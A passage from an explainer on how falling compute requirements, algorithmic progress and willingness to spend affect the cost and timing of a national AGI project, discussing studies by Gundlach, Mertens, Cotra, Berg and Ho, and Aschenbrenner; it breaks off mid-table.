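Researchers disagree about whether to count distilled models. Epoch AI's Rosetta Stone paper leaves them out because it aims to measure how compute relates to capability at the frontier. Scher argues that they belong in any measure of catch-up, since developers will by default use existing models to train new ones. There are exceptions, such as Anthropic's reported decision to cut off OpenAI employees' access to Claude. Adding distilled models back made little difference to the Rosetta Stone results. This is only weak evidence that distillation matters less than people think, because developers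 often don't disclose whether they distilled a model, and some of the supposedly undistilled models may have been distilled.

Followers also benefit from published methods. The first developer pays for failed experiments, and a follower who reads about the successful approach can skip many of them. Even when the first developer publishes nothing, knowing that the capability is possible makes it easier for followers to justify spending on an attempt and to keep going when early results are poor.

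Some abilities are harder to copy cheaply. *Densing Law of LLMs* (2024) estimated that the number of parameters needed for a given level of performance halves about every three months, a fall of about 16× a year. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, argues that this applies to skills such as reasoning and following instructions but not to factual recall. A model can't work out the year an obscure student contest began, so it has to store the fact, and a parameter can hold only a few bits. Li tested models on 1,400 questions of varying obscurity. Among 100 open-weight models with known release dates, newer models recalled no more than older ones of the same size. A model that can search a database may not need to store so much. But a government that wants a model to have absorbed the details of many specialist fields will probably need a large one, which takes more compute to train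 on each word of text.

### Capabilities that nobody has reached

Only the slower frontier rate applies to a capability that no model has reached yet. Scher's lines all begin with the first model to pass a threshold, and the price studies begin with the first model to reach a given score.

A planner can apply the frontier rate up to the first successful run and the faster rate after it. In the earlier example, with a frontier rate of 3× a year, a first successful run in year 3 takes 3.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP and costs about $17 billion. If the requirement then falls 20× a year, as Scher expects, a copy in year 4 takes about 1.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP and costs about $650 million. Applying 20× from the start would give a year-3 cost of $57 million, about 300 times too low.

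This mistake is easy to make when a range combines different kinds of rate. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, gives a range of 3× to 60× a year for the fall in compute needed to reach a given level of capability. The bottom of that range is Ho and colleagues' pre-training rate, and the top is Scher's catch-up rate. The upper figures are relevant to a risk raised in the paper, that small, unmonitored groups of chips could eventually be enough to train dangerous models, because the people using them could copy what others had done.

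The price-of-use rates apply to the budget of a project that intends to be first only after it succeeds. Its system would probably be expensive to run at first, as frontier models are now. The project could then distil its model and improve its software. Gundlach's 3× a year for algorithms, multiplied by about 1.3× for hardware, would cut the cost of a given amount of work by roughly 4× a year. The 13× figure is less cautious because it comes from market prices, and some of the fall may reflect shrinking profit margins.

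## Does efficiency improve with time alone, or because somebody spends?

The cost formula raises the yearly algorithmic gain a to the power t, which assumes that a government that waits three years gets three years of gains without spending anything. But the estimates of a come from a period in which developers also made their training runs several times larger every year. If the gains depended on that growth, they could slow or stop when the spending does.

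It also matters who spends. When researchers elsewhere publish a better method, a project can adopt it with little spending of its own. Other gains cost the project money, because it has to employ the researchers, run the experiments or buy the data itself.

### Retraining old designs

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to identify the innovations behind the efficiency gains measured since 2012. They took a small modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced one component at a time with an older alternative, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same error. Most components mattered little. The modern method of representing word positions made training 1.44× as efficient, and a newer activation function, a simple operation applied throughout the network, gave a 1.17× gain. The largest gains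 were 1.9×, from moving a step that keeps the model's internal numbers in a stable range, and 1.7×, from a better optimiser, the rule that adjusts the parameters during training.

The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains from four components gave 3.55×, but when Gundlach and colleagues reverted all four together, the difference was only 1.33×. They compare reverting a single component to putting a Model T engine into a modern car. The car might run worse than the original Model T, so the test would exaggerate how much engines have improved. A planner who multiplies the savings reported for separate techniques will overstate the total in the same way.

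They then trained three designs at many sizes, up to 29 million parameters. These were the modern transformer, the transformer with the four older components, and an LSTM (long short-term memory network), a design from before the transformer. For each one they fitted

error − 1.9 = q × C^(−s)

where C is training compute, 1.9 is the error that no model can remove, q is a constant, and s sets how quickly the error falls. They found s = 0.093 for the modern transformer, 0.089 for the older one and 0.067 for the LSTM. The two transformers improve at nearly the same rate, so the newer components save about the same proportion of compute at every scale. The LSTM improves more slowly and falls further behind as runs grow.

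An LSTM needs compute proportional to C^(0.089/0.067), or C^1.33, to match an older transformer trained with compute C. The transformer's advantage therefore grows as C^0.33, and roughly doubles whenever compute rises tenfold. Training compute for notable models grew about 4.1× a year, and 4.1^0.33 is about 1.6. If a developer adopted the transformer in 2017, invented nothing afterwards and kept buying more compute at that rate, its algorithms would seem to improve by about 1.6× a year relative to the LSTM, but would show no progress relative to the transformer it already had.

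A change in how developers divide compute between model size and training text also improved efficiency only at large scales. A rule published in 2020 put most of any extra compute into a larger model, while a 2022 rule, known as Chinchilla scaling, increased model size and training text in equal proportion. The two rules perform about equally well at the scales used to derive the first, but Chinchilla scaling does better at larger ones. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that switching to it made training 3.7 times as efficient at 2023 scales. They attribute 88 per cent of the efficiency gains they could explain, measured in logarithms, to the transformer and Chinchilla scaling combined.

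The current version of the paper puts the total gain at 3,360× from 2012 to 2023, or 2.1× a year, down from 6,930× in an earlier version. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the gain could be as little as 20×, less than the 32× from ten years of Moore's law. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) makes a similar comparison using an earlier version's figures for 2017 to 2025. Efficiency rose 21,400×, or about 3.5× a year, as compute grew, but would have risen only 155×, or about 1.9× a year, if developers had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. Most of that smaller gain comes from the single switch to the transformer.

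These results point to a possible double count in an AGI budget. F is the compute the target would need with year-0 methods. If the planner derived F from transformer scaling laws, it already includes the transformer's advantage at very large scale. Part of the historical rate a comes from that same advantage, so reducing F at the full historical rate counts it twice.

Gundlach and colleagues, however, extrapolated far beyond the scale of their experiments. The final experiments all ran in three days on eight GPUs, and Epoch AI points out that the LSTM runs stayed below 10¹⁷ FLOP, about six orders of magnitude short of the largest scale in the extrapolation. Changing the gap between the LSTM and transformer slopes by 25 per cent moves the estimated total gain from 485× to 35,860×, or from about 1.8× to 2.6× a year. LSTM scaling has also been studied very little, and better settings might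 narrow the gap. The experiments did not vary the training data or include post-training, where gains may behave differently.

### Comparing 809 models

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, approached the question from the other end, with models that developers had already released. They collected scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, for 809 models from October 2022 to March 2025, and fitted

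log-odds of score = constant + β × log₁₀(compute) + period effect + developer effect + remainder

The period effect measures improvements shared by all developers at a given time. The developer effect measures proprietary technique, the "secret sauce" of the title. The remainder is specific to each model. With β estimated at 0.789, a period effect of 0.692 is equivalent to multiplying compute by 10^(0.692/0.789), or 7.5×.

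The shared gain between the first period, which ended in September 2023, and the last, which began in July 2024, is about 3.5× a year, measured from the middle of one period to the middle of the other. But the gain did not build up steadily. The effect for the middle period was already 0.702, and the regression shows no further shared progress after it. The estimates are too imprecise to rule out some, and the study excludes reasoning models, the main innovation of the last period. Even so, a steady rate would have produced a clear rise between the second and third periods.

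Compute explains most of the improvement at the frontier. The best model in the first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, scored 30 per cent after a correction for guessing, and the best in the last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, scored 85 per cent. Mertens and colleagues estimate that GPT-4.5 used nearly 5,000 times as much training compute. The score rose by 2.5 in log-odds. Compute contributed 2.9, shared progress 0.7 and the difference between developers 0.3. A loss of 1.3 partly offset these gains, because GPT-4.5 was less efficient relative to other OpenAI models than Llama 2 was relative to other Meta models.

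The compute figure for GPT-4.5, about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, is an outside estimate from the website LifeArchitect.ai, and Mertens and colleagues warn that such estimates are very uncertain. Another estimate, mentioned earlier in connection with GPT-5, is twenty times lower. At that figure, with the same β, compute would have grown about 250× and contributed 1.9 of the 2.5. Scaling would still be the largest factor but would no longer account for the whole rise. When Mertens and colleagues removed every model that relied on the website's estimates, scaling still dominated in the remaining models.

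Below the frontier, algorithms mattered much more. The compute needed for a score of 15 per cent fell 50-fold among major developers, with shared and proprietary techniques contributing about equally. With small developers included, it fell nearly 8,000-fold. Mertens and colleagues estimate that Microsoft used compute about 61 times as efficiently as small developers did, and DeepSeek 2.3 times as efficiently. Within a single company, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency used compute 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th.

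The cheap copies came from many developers' work on small models, while the frontier advanced mostly because a few companies paid for larger training runs. A project that intends to be first would be in the same position as those companies.

### Algorithms that need compute to pay off

If algorithms are worth more at larger scale, there may be a limit to how far better algorithms can replace compute. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, illustrate this with a deliberately extreme model. Researchers usually assume that capability C tracks effective compute, A × T, where A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training compute. The alternative is

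C = min(A, T) × T

where min(A, T) is the smaller of the two. Once A is larger than T, further improvements in algorithms do nothing until someone pays for more compute.

Suppose a government wants a capability of 10,000 on this scale. With A = 10 it needs T = 1,000, and with A = 100 it needs T = 100. With A = 1,000 it still needs T = 100, because at any smaller T, compute limits how much the algorithms can contribute. Better algorithms make the target cheaper only until A reaches the square root of the target, which is 100 here. After that, the cost falls only if chips get cheaper.

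Nobody has shown that real algorithms have such a hard limit. Cunningham and colleagues also offer another explanation for the pattern in the Origin paper, that researchers found algorithms suited to large runs because runs were getting larger. If compute had been scarce, researchers would have had more reason to look for methods that make better use of small runs, as university laboratories do. Algorithms might then have improved faster at a fixed amount of compute than the historical record suggests.

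Other evidence suggests that some efficiency gains grow with scale while others shrink. Gundlach and colleagues treat the gain from mixture-of-experts designs, in which each word passes through only part of the model, as a constant 2×. Forethought cites two studies in which this gain grows with scale, one putting it at 7× at 10²² FLOP and the other at 20× at 10²⁰ FLOP. It also cites work in which filtering the training data helps small runs but eventually harms large ones.

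### Progress without larger runs

Some recent progress is hard to attribute to scale. Epoch AI notes that capabilities improved in the year to early 2026 without much growth in training compute, and Kaplan's figures for the 2026 Claude models are consistent with this. The compute needed to match an old model has also kept falling. Cunningham and colleagues report that algorithmic progress cut the training time needed to reach GPT-2's error by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5× a year.

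*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares the costs of training two models with similar abilities. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019. Nanochat, a small model by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, matches it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks for $73. The post tentatively attributes this 600-fold fall to gains of 6× in hardware, 5× in learning algorithms, 2.5× in engineering and 8× in data. Without the hardware gain, the fall is about 100× in seven years, or 1.9× a year. The post estimates that core algorithms, excluding the transformer and Chinchilla scaling, have improved less than tenfold since 2018.

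Better data may be the largest part of what researchers call algorithmic progress. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Millidge, 2025) compares Meta's Llama 2, which learned mostly from random web pages, with Alibaba's later Qwen3, which learned from huge amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions. Gains of this kind don't require a larger training run, but somebody pays for the data, and a budget that counts only FLOP would leave out that spending. Surge AI, which sells training data, had revenue of more than $1 billion by August 2025, according to Epoch AI.

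Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, measured the efficiency gains anyone could get from published work. They took one public training recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained models on combinations of them, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. At that scale, the newer data made training 12× as efficient and the newer recipes 3.7×. Using the latest recipe and data together improved efficiency by 1.57× a year. Patel and Han caution that many improvements to models only help in larger runs, where they keep training stable or make it fast enough to be practical. Data filtering may matter less there, because a large model can absorb more mediocre text.

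This evidence weakens the claim that algorithmic progress is mostly a by-product of larger runs. It does not show that progress would continue if everyone stopped spending, because the developers who improved the data and methods were investing heavily throughout.

### Where a project's gains come from

A planner can split the yearly efficiency gain, a, by source. If the total gain is 3× and published work accounts for 1.57×, the remaining factor of 1.9 has to come from the project itself or from rivals who keep their methods secret.

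When the gains come from others' published work, waiting saves money roughly as the formula implies, though perhaps more slowly. If efficiency improves 1.57× a year, the trillion-dollar run in the earlier example would cost about $118 billion in year 3, against $17 billion at 3×. The public rate at large scale could be higher, since Patel and Han's experiments were small, but it also depends on other developers continuing to spend and publish. Whitfill and colleagues treat algorithmic progress as a result of investment in compute, so in their model slower growth in compute also slows algorithmic progress. If high costs or power shortages stopped the growth of training runs worldwide, the free gains might shrink while a government was waiting for them.

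If efficiency gains require the project's own large experiments, waiting without spending brings only cheaper chips, and the final run still costs about $455 billion in year 3. If the project instead spends $20 billion a year on experiments and doubles its efficiency each year, the final run costs $57 billion and the whole programme $117 billion. That is far cheaper, but the government has to spend $60 billion in years when it had planned to spend nothing.

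Small experiments can't always replace large ones. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) compares new optimisers with AdamW, the standard one. With one setting, the advantage of an optimiser called ADANA over AdamW shrinks as models grow, but with another it increases to about 1.4×. A project that tested only small models could easily choose the wrong setting. It would also have to do its own engineering to keep a new, larger cluster of chips running efficiently, because published papers can only partly replace that work.

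Efficiency gains that rivals make and keep secret lower only the rivals' costs. If the leader improves 3× a year and the project gets only the 1.57× from public progress, matching the leader after three years takes about seven times the leader's compute. The 61-fold differences between developers suggest an even larger disadvantage, but they come mainly from small models. In the same regression, the gap between OpenAI and Meta is only about 2.2×, and that estimate is very imprecise. A project that combined the leading companies' staff and methods, as well as their chips, would have many of these secrets from the start. Otherwise it would have to rediscover them or wait for them to leak.

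## How did the biological-anchors model set falling compute needs against willingness to spend?

The cost formula estimates the cost of AGI in each year, but forecasting when somebody will build it also requires an estimate of what they would pay. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) presented the first detailed model to combine the two. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk, modelled the arrival of transformative AI (TAI). She defined this as AI that would raise world economic growth from about 3 per cent a year to about 30 per cent, a higher bar than most definitions of AGI. She estimated how much compute TAI would need, then looked for the year in which the most willing spender could afford it.

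### The compute requirement

Cotra put the human brain at the equivalent of 10¹⁵ FLOP a second, and guessed that a transformative model built with 2020 methods would need ten times that to think at human speed. In an ordinary neural network, 10¹⁶ FLOP a second implies about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses. The cost of training is then

training compute = FLOP per second of thinking × seconds per training example × number of examples

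The number of examples rises with the number of parameters, at a rate Cotra took from experiments on language models. The seconds per example, which she called the effective horizon, measure how long the model has to act before it gets useful feedback. That is about a second for predicting the next word and might be a year for learning a difficult new skill from scratch. This was her largest source of uncertainty, so she split it into short, medium and long ranges. Her figures work out at roughly 10³⁰ FLOP for each second of horizon. The medium range has a median of 8.8 hours, or about 32,000 seconds, which gives 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP.

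She added three cruder anchors:

- **Lifetime.** A brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP a second for a billion seconds (about 32 years) does 10²⁴ FLOP. Cotra multiplied this by 1,000, partly because AI models need far more data than people do. GPT-3 trained on about a hundred lifetimes' worth of reading.
- **Genome.** This anchor keeps the long horizon but assumes only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, about 750 million.
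- **Evolution.** Cotra assumed that 10²¹ animals were alive at any time, each with a nervous system like a nematode worm's doing 10⁴ FLOP a second. Over the 10¹⁶ seconds or so since the first neurons, that comes to 10⁴¹ FLOP.

She then ruled out amounts of compute that were already cheap in 2020, reasoning that some company would have built TAI with them if it could. This raised the lifetime median from 10²⁷ to 10²⁸ FLOP and barely changed most of the other medians. She gave the medium horizon 30 per cent of the weight, the short horizon 20, the long horizon 15, evolution and the genome 10 each, and the lifetime anchor 5. She left the last 10 per cent for the possibility that none of these amounts would be enough.

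### Three curves

Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, which found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, had halved every 16 months. She lengthened the halving time to between 2 and 3.5 years, depending on the anchor, because researchers can tune their methods directly for a narrow benchmark but not for a system that nobody has built. She capped the total gain at between one and five orders of magnitude, with higher caps for anchors that required more compute. She had spent less time on this part than on any of the model's other three main parts.

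For hardware, she started from 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar in 2020 and assumed a doubling every 2.5 years, up to a limit of 10²⁴. She considered the forecast plausible until about 2040 and much less reliable after that.

The spending curve is the part of the model most relevant to a government. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* collects the passages that explain it. Cotra expected the most expensive training run to cost $1 billion by 2025. She based her 2040 estimate on company finances. The largest technology companies had $50 billion to $100 billion or more in cash, were worth about ten times that, and could perhaps borrow 10 to 50 per cent of their value for a sufficiently promising project. That made a project costing hundreds of billions possible. Since she expected a whole project to cost 2 to 10 times as much as the compute for its final training run, she settled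 on $100 billion for the final run. Going from $1 billion to $100 billion in 15 years means spending doubles about every 2.3 years.

After that, Cotra capped the cost of a single run at 1 per cent of the GDP of the largest economy, which she assumed would grow 3 per cent a year. She compared this with the Manhattan Project, which cost about 1.7 per cent of a year's GDP over five years, and Apollo, which cost about 3.6 per cent over its four peak years. Since the final run is only part of a project's cost, the cap implies spending around 1 per cent of GDP every year for five years. That exceeds the peak-year shares in Berg and Ho's definition of a national project. If spending doubles every two years from $1 billion in 2025, it reaches the cap in about 2042. Cotra's spreadsheet uses a doubling time of 2.5 years because she expected growth to slow as spending neared the cap.

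### Where the curves cross

The crossing date follows from the cost formula. Let W be what the most willing spender would pay in year 0 and s the yearly growth in that sum. The run becomes affordable when

F ÷ (P × aᵗ × hᵗ) = W × sᵗ

Solving for t gives

t = ln(F ÷ (P × W)) ÷ ln(a × h × s)

F ÷ (P × W) is how many times too expensive the run is at the start. Suppose this gap is one million. If algorithms and hardware each double in efficiency every 2.5 years, their yearly growth factors, a and h, are both 1.32. If spending doubles every two years, its factor, s, is 1.41. Together they shrink the gap by a factor of 2.46 a year, so it closes in ln(1,000,000) ÷ ln(2.46) = 13.8 ÷ 0.90, or about 15 years. If algorithms improve 3× a year instead, the combined factor is 5.6 and the gap closes in about 8 years.

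The table below applies the same method to each anchor. The assumed 2025 budget of $1 billion buys 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP at the 2020 report's prices. Spending doubles every two years until it reaches the cap, and the calculation ignores the ceilings on algorithmic and hardware progress.

| Anchor | Median FLOP with 2020 methods | Affordable if algorithms double every 2.5 years | Affordable if algorithms improve 3× a year |
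|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 2027 | before 2025 |
| Short horizon | 10³¹ | 2035 | 2028 |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | 2041 | 2031 |
| Medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 2044 | 2032 |
| Long horizon | 10³⁸ | 2058 | 2037 |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 2070 | 2041 |

The anchors differ by a factor of ten trillion, but the dates in the third column span only 43 years because exponential growth covers large ratios in relatively few years. Cotra's full model used a wide probability distribution around each anchor and curves that flatten. It gave a 46 per cent chance that the necessary compute would be affordable by 2050, and she took 2050 as her median date for TAI.

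The ceilings matter a great deal in the last column. At 3× a year, algorithmic progress reaches a ceiling of five orders of magnitude in about ten and a half years. If progress then stopped, the evolution anchor's date would move from 2041 to about 2078.

A government does not have to follow the companies' spending curve. Suppose one had gone straight to the cap in 2025, spending about $230 billion on Cotra's assumptions, when companies would have paid $1 billion. With a gap of one million and her rates, the run would become affordable after about 14 years instead of 15, because the companies would nearly have reached the cap by then. If algorithms improved 3× a year, it would take 6 years instead of 8. Going straight to the cap saves more time when the gap is smaller. With a gap of 10,000 and her rates, it shortens the wait from 10 years to 6.

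### Objections and replies

The anchors drew the most criticism. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, argued that algorithm design by researchers and natural selection are such different processes that the compute one requires is no guide to the compute the other requires. He also expected a new paradigm to make the calculation irrelevant. In his critique, written as a dialogue, the character who speaks for Open Philanthropy replies that the model already has a term for algorithmic progress and is not very sensitive to it. *Biological Anchors*, a 2022 review on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, covers the dispute.

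That reply was correct for the values Cotra considered. With a millionfold gap, changing the halving time from 2 years to 3.5 moves the crossing date by less than three years. The actual halving time was well outside that range.

Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy gave a different defence. In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, he argued that most of the critique attacked assumptions the report explicitly does not make. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he agreed with most of the specific weaknesses people had pointed out but still found the method useful for setting limits. Cotra thought it very likely that an evolution-sized amount of compute, or less, would be enough with 2020 methods. If that's right, the table's 2070 is a rough upper limit on the date, whichever anchor is closest to the truth. That isn't much help to a budget office,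 though, because it gives little indication of what a project would cost in 2030.

People who accept the comparison with the brain still disagree widely about its computing power. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, put it at 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP a second, at least 100,000 times Cotra's figure. Raising the training requirement by the same factor would delay the crossing date by about 13 years at her rates. They are no more pessimistic than Cotra about hardware, since they allow up to a hundredfold improvement in 15 years and she assumed 64-fold. Their overall probability of 0.4 per cent also depends on events outside her model, such as cheap robots and the absence of a major war.

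In *Roodman's Thoughts on Biological Anchors*, a review of a draft from April 2020, David Roodman objected mainly to the way the report combined very different hypotheses. But according to Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, keeping only the medium-horizon anchor barely changes the model's dates, because the very high and very low anchors roughly cancel out.

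One group of forecasters expected spending to grow much more slowly than the model assumed. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 169 participants, 80 of them superforecasters (people with strong records in earlier forecasting contests). The superforecasters' median forecast for the cost of the most expensive training run by the end of 2024 was $35 million, and their forecasts for later years implied that this cost would double only every 8.4 years. Some argued that status had driven recent spending, or that companies would soon run out of money. When Hadshar put the superforecasters' forecasts into Cotra's model, the median date moved from 2050 to about 2090, even though they expected faster algorithmic progress than Cotra did. Spending accounted for more of the difference than any other input. By 2023, Epoch AI's cost estimate for the largest run so far had already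 passed the superforecasters' 2024 figure.

The model also treats spending and algorithmic progress as independent, although each affects the other. According to Epoch AI, cheaper training raises spending if AI can readily replace other goods and labour, because companies then move more of their budgets to it. If AI mainly works alongside them, spending falls. More efficient water use has often raised total consumption, while more efficient cars have mostly saved fuel. Algorithmic progress, in turn, depends partly on research spending.

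In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) accepted this second point and said that a better model would derive progress from investment in research. She thought profitable AI products would probably attract more of that investment than the historical trend implied. She moved her median forecast for TAI from 2050 to 2040 and put the chance of TAI by 2030 at 15 per cent.

Her largest change was to treat automating most AI research as a sufficient target, because she thought the resulting systems could quickly produce the rest. That target requires a smaller model and shorter training examples than automating all of science. She also raised her 2020 estimate of FLOP per dollar nearly tenfold, because better chips had come out, large companies paid much less than the rental price, and developers were using chips more efficiently. In the example with a gap of one million,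 a tenfold correction moves the crossing about two and a half years earlier.

Readers of the update disagreed about Chinchilla scaling, which calls for more training text per parameter than Cotra had assumed. If TAI needs a model the size of a brain, following Chinchilla scaling makes training it more expensive. One commenter found this odd, since a developer could keep using the old scaling rule. Another suggested that brains are large because animals can't live long enough to gather more data, so a smaller model with more data might match them.

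### How the assumptions held up by 2026

The model's largest error was its assumed rate of algorithmic progress. Astral Codex Ten compares Cotra's assumption of about 1.3× a year with an actual rate of 3×, which is at the low end of current estimates. From 2020 to 2026, progress of 3× a year cuts the compute requirement 729-fold, while Cotra's rate cuts it about 5-fold, so her model would put the cost of a given target in 2026 about 140 times too high.

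Her caution explains less than half of the error. If she had used Hernandez and Brown's 16-month halving unchanged, the gap of one million would have closed in about 12 years instead of 15, still well above the 8 years that 3× gives. Most of the error came from the evidence available in 2020, which was about image classification. Astral Codex Ten suggests that matching AlexNet was an easy task with few savings left to find, while frontier language models had much more room to improve.

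The report's forecasts for spending and hardware were much closer. Its figures for 2025 imply a largest run of 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and the lower outside estimate for GPT-4.5, released that year, is 2 × 10²⁶. At Cotra's revised 2022 prices, 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP would cost only about $100 million. She had overestimated spending and underestimated how much compute a dollar would buy, and the two errors partly cancelled. In 2022 she also became less confident that anyone would pay $1 billion for a run by 2025.

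Her assumed spending growth after 2025 looks too slow for total investment but perhaps too fast for single runs. Genewein and colleagues put growth at 2.5× a year, against her 1.41×. At 2.5×, a $1 billion run would reach the GDP cap in about 2031 instead of 2042. But most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP, which suggests that developers are putting much of the extra money into experiments, running models for customers and other uses of chips. A willingness-to-spend curve based on total AI investment would therefore overstate what companies will pay for one run.

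Astral Codex Ten reports that effective compute grew 10.7× a year, while Cotra and Tom Davidson, whose model came later, had both forecast 3.6×. The 3.6× reflects the rapid early growth that both expected. From 2025 onwards, Cotra's curves, multiplied together, give growth of only about 2.5× a year.

The anchors themselves are harder to check. Astral Codex Ten argues that the short horizon is too short, since models can already do most tasks that take people seconds without having transformed the economy. It also argues that a horizon of years is unnecessary, because people can split most work into shorter tasks. But this treats the horizon as the length of a task, while Cotra's horizon is the length of a training example. She pointed out that skills learned on short examples can carry over to longer tasks. OpenAI's bot for the video game Dota learned with a horizon of about two minutes and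 won games that lasted 20 minutes.

### What later models changed

Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* keeps most of the biological-anchors model's structure, with separate components for investment, hardware prices, algorithmic progress and the compute requirement. It uses neural scaling laws instead of the brain to bound the compute a transformative model would need.

Davidson's 2023 compute-centric model made progress in hardware and software depend on research effort, with AI systems doing a growing share of that research as they improve. This feedback moved the median date from about 2053 to 2043. When John Crox reran the model in 2025 with Epoch AI's measured growth rates, it gave 2030, so correcting the inputs made a larger difference than adding the feedback.

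GATE, which Epoch AI released in 2025, replaces the fixed spending curve with investors who choose how much to spend on chips and research by weighing the cost against the output they expect from automation. Investment rises if AI becomes more productive, so the model needs no separate forecast of willingness to pay. Because investment in the model responds to economic returns, government spending for security reasons would have to be added to it.

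The AI Futures Model, which forecasters at the AI Futures Project maintain, uses the trend in METR's time horizons, instead of the brain, to estimate how much effective compute is needed. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the original version forecast the arrival of an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Using time horizons ties the compute estimate for such a system to measured abilities, but the forecasters must judge how long a task an AI has to complete before it can replace an engineer, and a small change in that threshold can multiply the estimate several times.

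## How do published national AGI cost projections treat efficiency gains?

Cotra's model and its successors all include a term for algorithmic progress. Most published cost estimates for a national AGI project omit it, even when they discuss algorithmic progress a few pages earlier. Whether that is a mistake depends on what the estimate holds constant.

A fixed-budget projection starts from a sum of money. Under the cost formula, B dollars spent in year t buy B × P × aᵗ × hᵗ of effective compute, so efficiency gains improve the result without changing the cost. A fixed-capability projection starts from what the system must be able to do, so the same gains lower the cost. A parity projection starts from a position relative to other developers, such as matching the best American laboratory. Gains that all developers share cancel out, so the cost depends on how much rivals spend.

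### Spending a fixed share of GDP

Berg and Ho assume that the US government spends $244 billion a year, the Apollo share of GDP, for three years. They then calculate how large a training run the chips could complete in 100 days by the end of 2027:

0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × (2.44 × 10¹¹) × (2.2 × 10¹⁰) × (8.64 × 10⁶) × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP

In the formula, 0.8 is the share of spending that goes to hardware. The bracket adds up three years of purchases, with each year's dollar buying 1.3 times as much computing speed as the last. A dollar's worth of H100 chips performs 2.2 × 10¹⁰ operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, and there are 8.64 million seconds in 100 days. The chips reach 40 per cent of their peak speed, and the final 2 accounts for their running twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic. Spending at the Manhattan Project's share of GDP, $122 billion a year, halves the result to about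 6 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

The bracket comes to 3.99. Without hardware improvement it would be 3, so cheaper computing adds only a third to the result. The effect is small because a chip bought in the first year never gets faster. A better training method, however, makes every chip the project owns more productive, whenever it was bought. At 3× a year, algorithmic gains over the two years between the first and last purchases would make the whole stock nine times as productive. The formula leaves out this factor because it estimates only physical compute, so using 10²⁹ FLOP to measure the project's likely achievement will underestimate it.

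As a check, Berg and Ho projected Nvidia's sales in the United States instead. This projection gave about $230 billion of hardware a year, 27 million H100-equivalent chips by the end of 2027, and a training run of 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Their headline figure of 2 × 10²⁹ lies between the two results. It is 10,000 times the compute of GPT-4 and about 500 times that of Grok 3, the largest model when they wrote. They estimate that the cluster would need 7.4 gigawatts of power, somewhat less than the gas-fired capacity that US companies already planned to add in 2027. Berg and Ho admit that their date could be too early, because trial runs and scaling experiments take time that extra spending can't easily shorten.

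A budget set this way depends on which precedent is chosen. Berg and Ho use 0.8 per cent of GDP for Apollo, while Aschenbrenner uses 0.4 per cent for both Apollo and the Manhattan Project. He also mentions Britain's railways, which drew private investment worth about 40 per cent of a year's GDP in the 1840s. The same share of US GDP would be $11 trillion over a decade, or an average of $1.1 trillion a year, more than four times Berg and Ho's yearly figure for Apollo.

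Private spending now exceeds all the usual government precedents. *Middle power AI agency* (2026), from the US think tank Brookings, puts the expected capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle at more than $700 billion in 2026. Not all of that is for AI, but an Apollo-sized programme would now spend about a third as much as the five companies together. To get ahead, such a project would need to take over the companies' chips as well as spend the money, as Berg and Ho assume in their definition.

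European sums are much smaller. Jakob Uszkoreit, a co-inventor of the transformer, estimates that a European effort needs €50 billion, mostly for data centres, according to osna.fm's *Pioneer Calls for €50B to Build European AI Sovereignty and Compute Power*. Governments have so far agreed to far less. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* describes a European Future AI Lab that will start work in the second quarter of 2027 with just over €1 billion in public and private funding.

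Algorithmic efficiency matters most for a budget of that size. At roughly 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, €1 billion buys chips for a run of about 10²⁶ FLOP, and Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with less compute than that. With Anthropic's methods, the lab could in principle afford one such run, but it doesn't have those methods, and it would also have to pay for staff, data and the experiments that come before a run.

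### Aschenbrenner's path to a trillion dollars

Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the best-known cost path in 2024, in chapter IIIa of *Situational Awareness*, "Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster". He extrapolated the growth in training compute, about 3.2× a year, and estimated the cost of the computing cluster needed at each date. He assumed total AI investment would grow more slowly, at about 2× a year.

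| Year | Largest cluster, in H100-equivalent chips | Cost of that cluster | Power | World AI investment that year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 10,000 | $500 million | 10 MW | not given |
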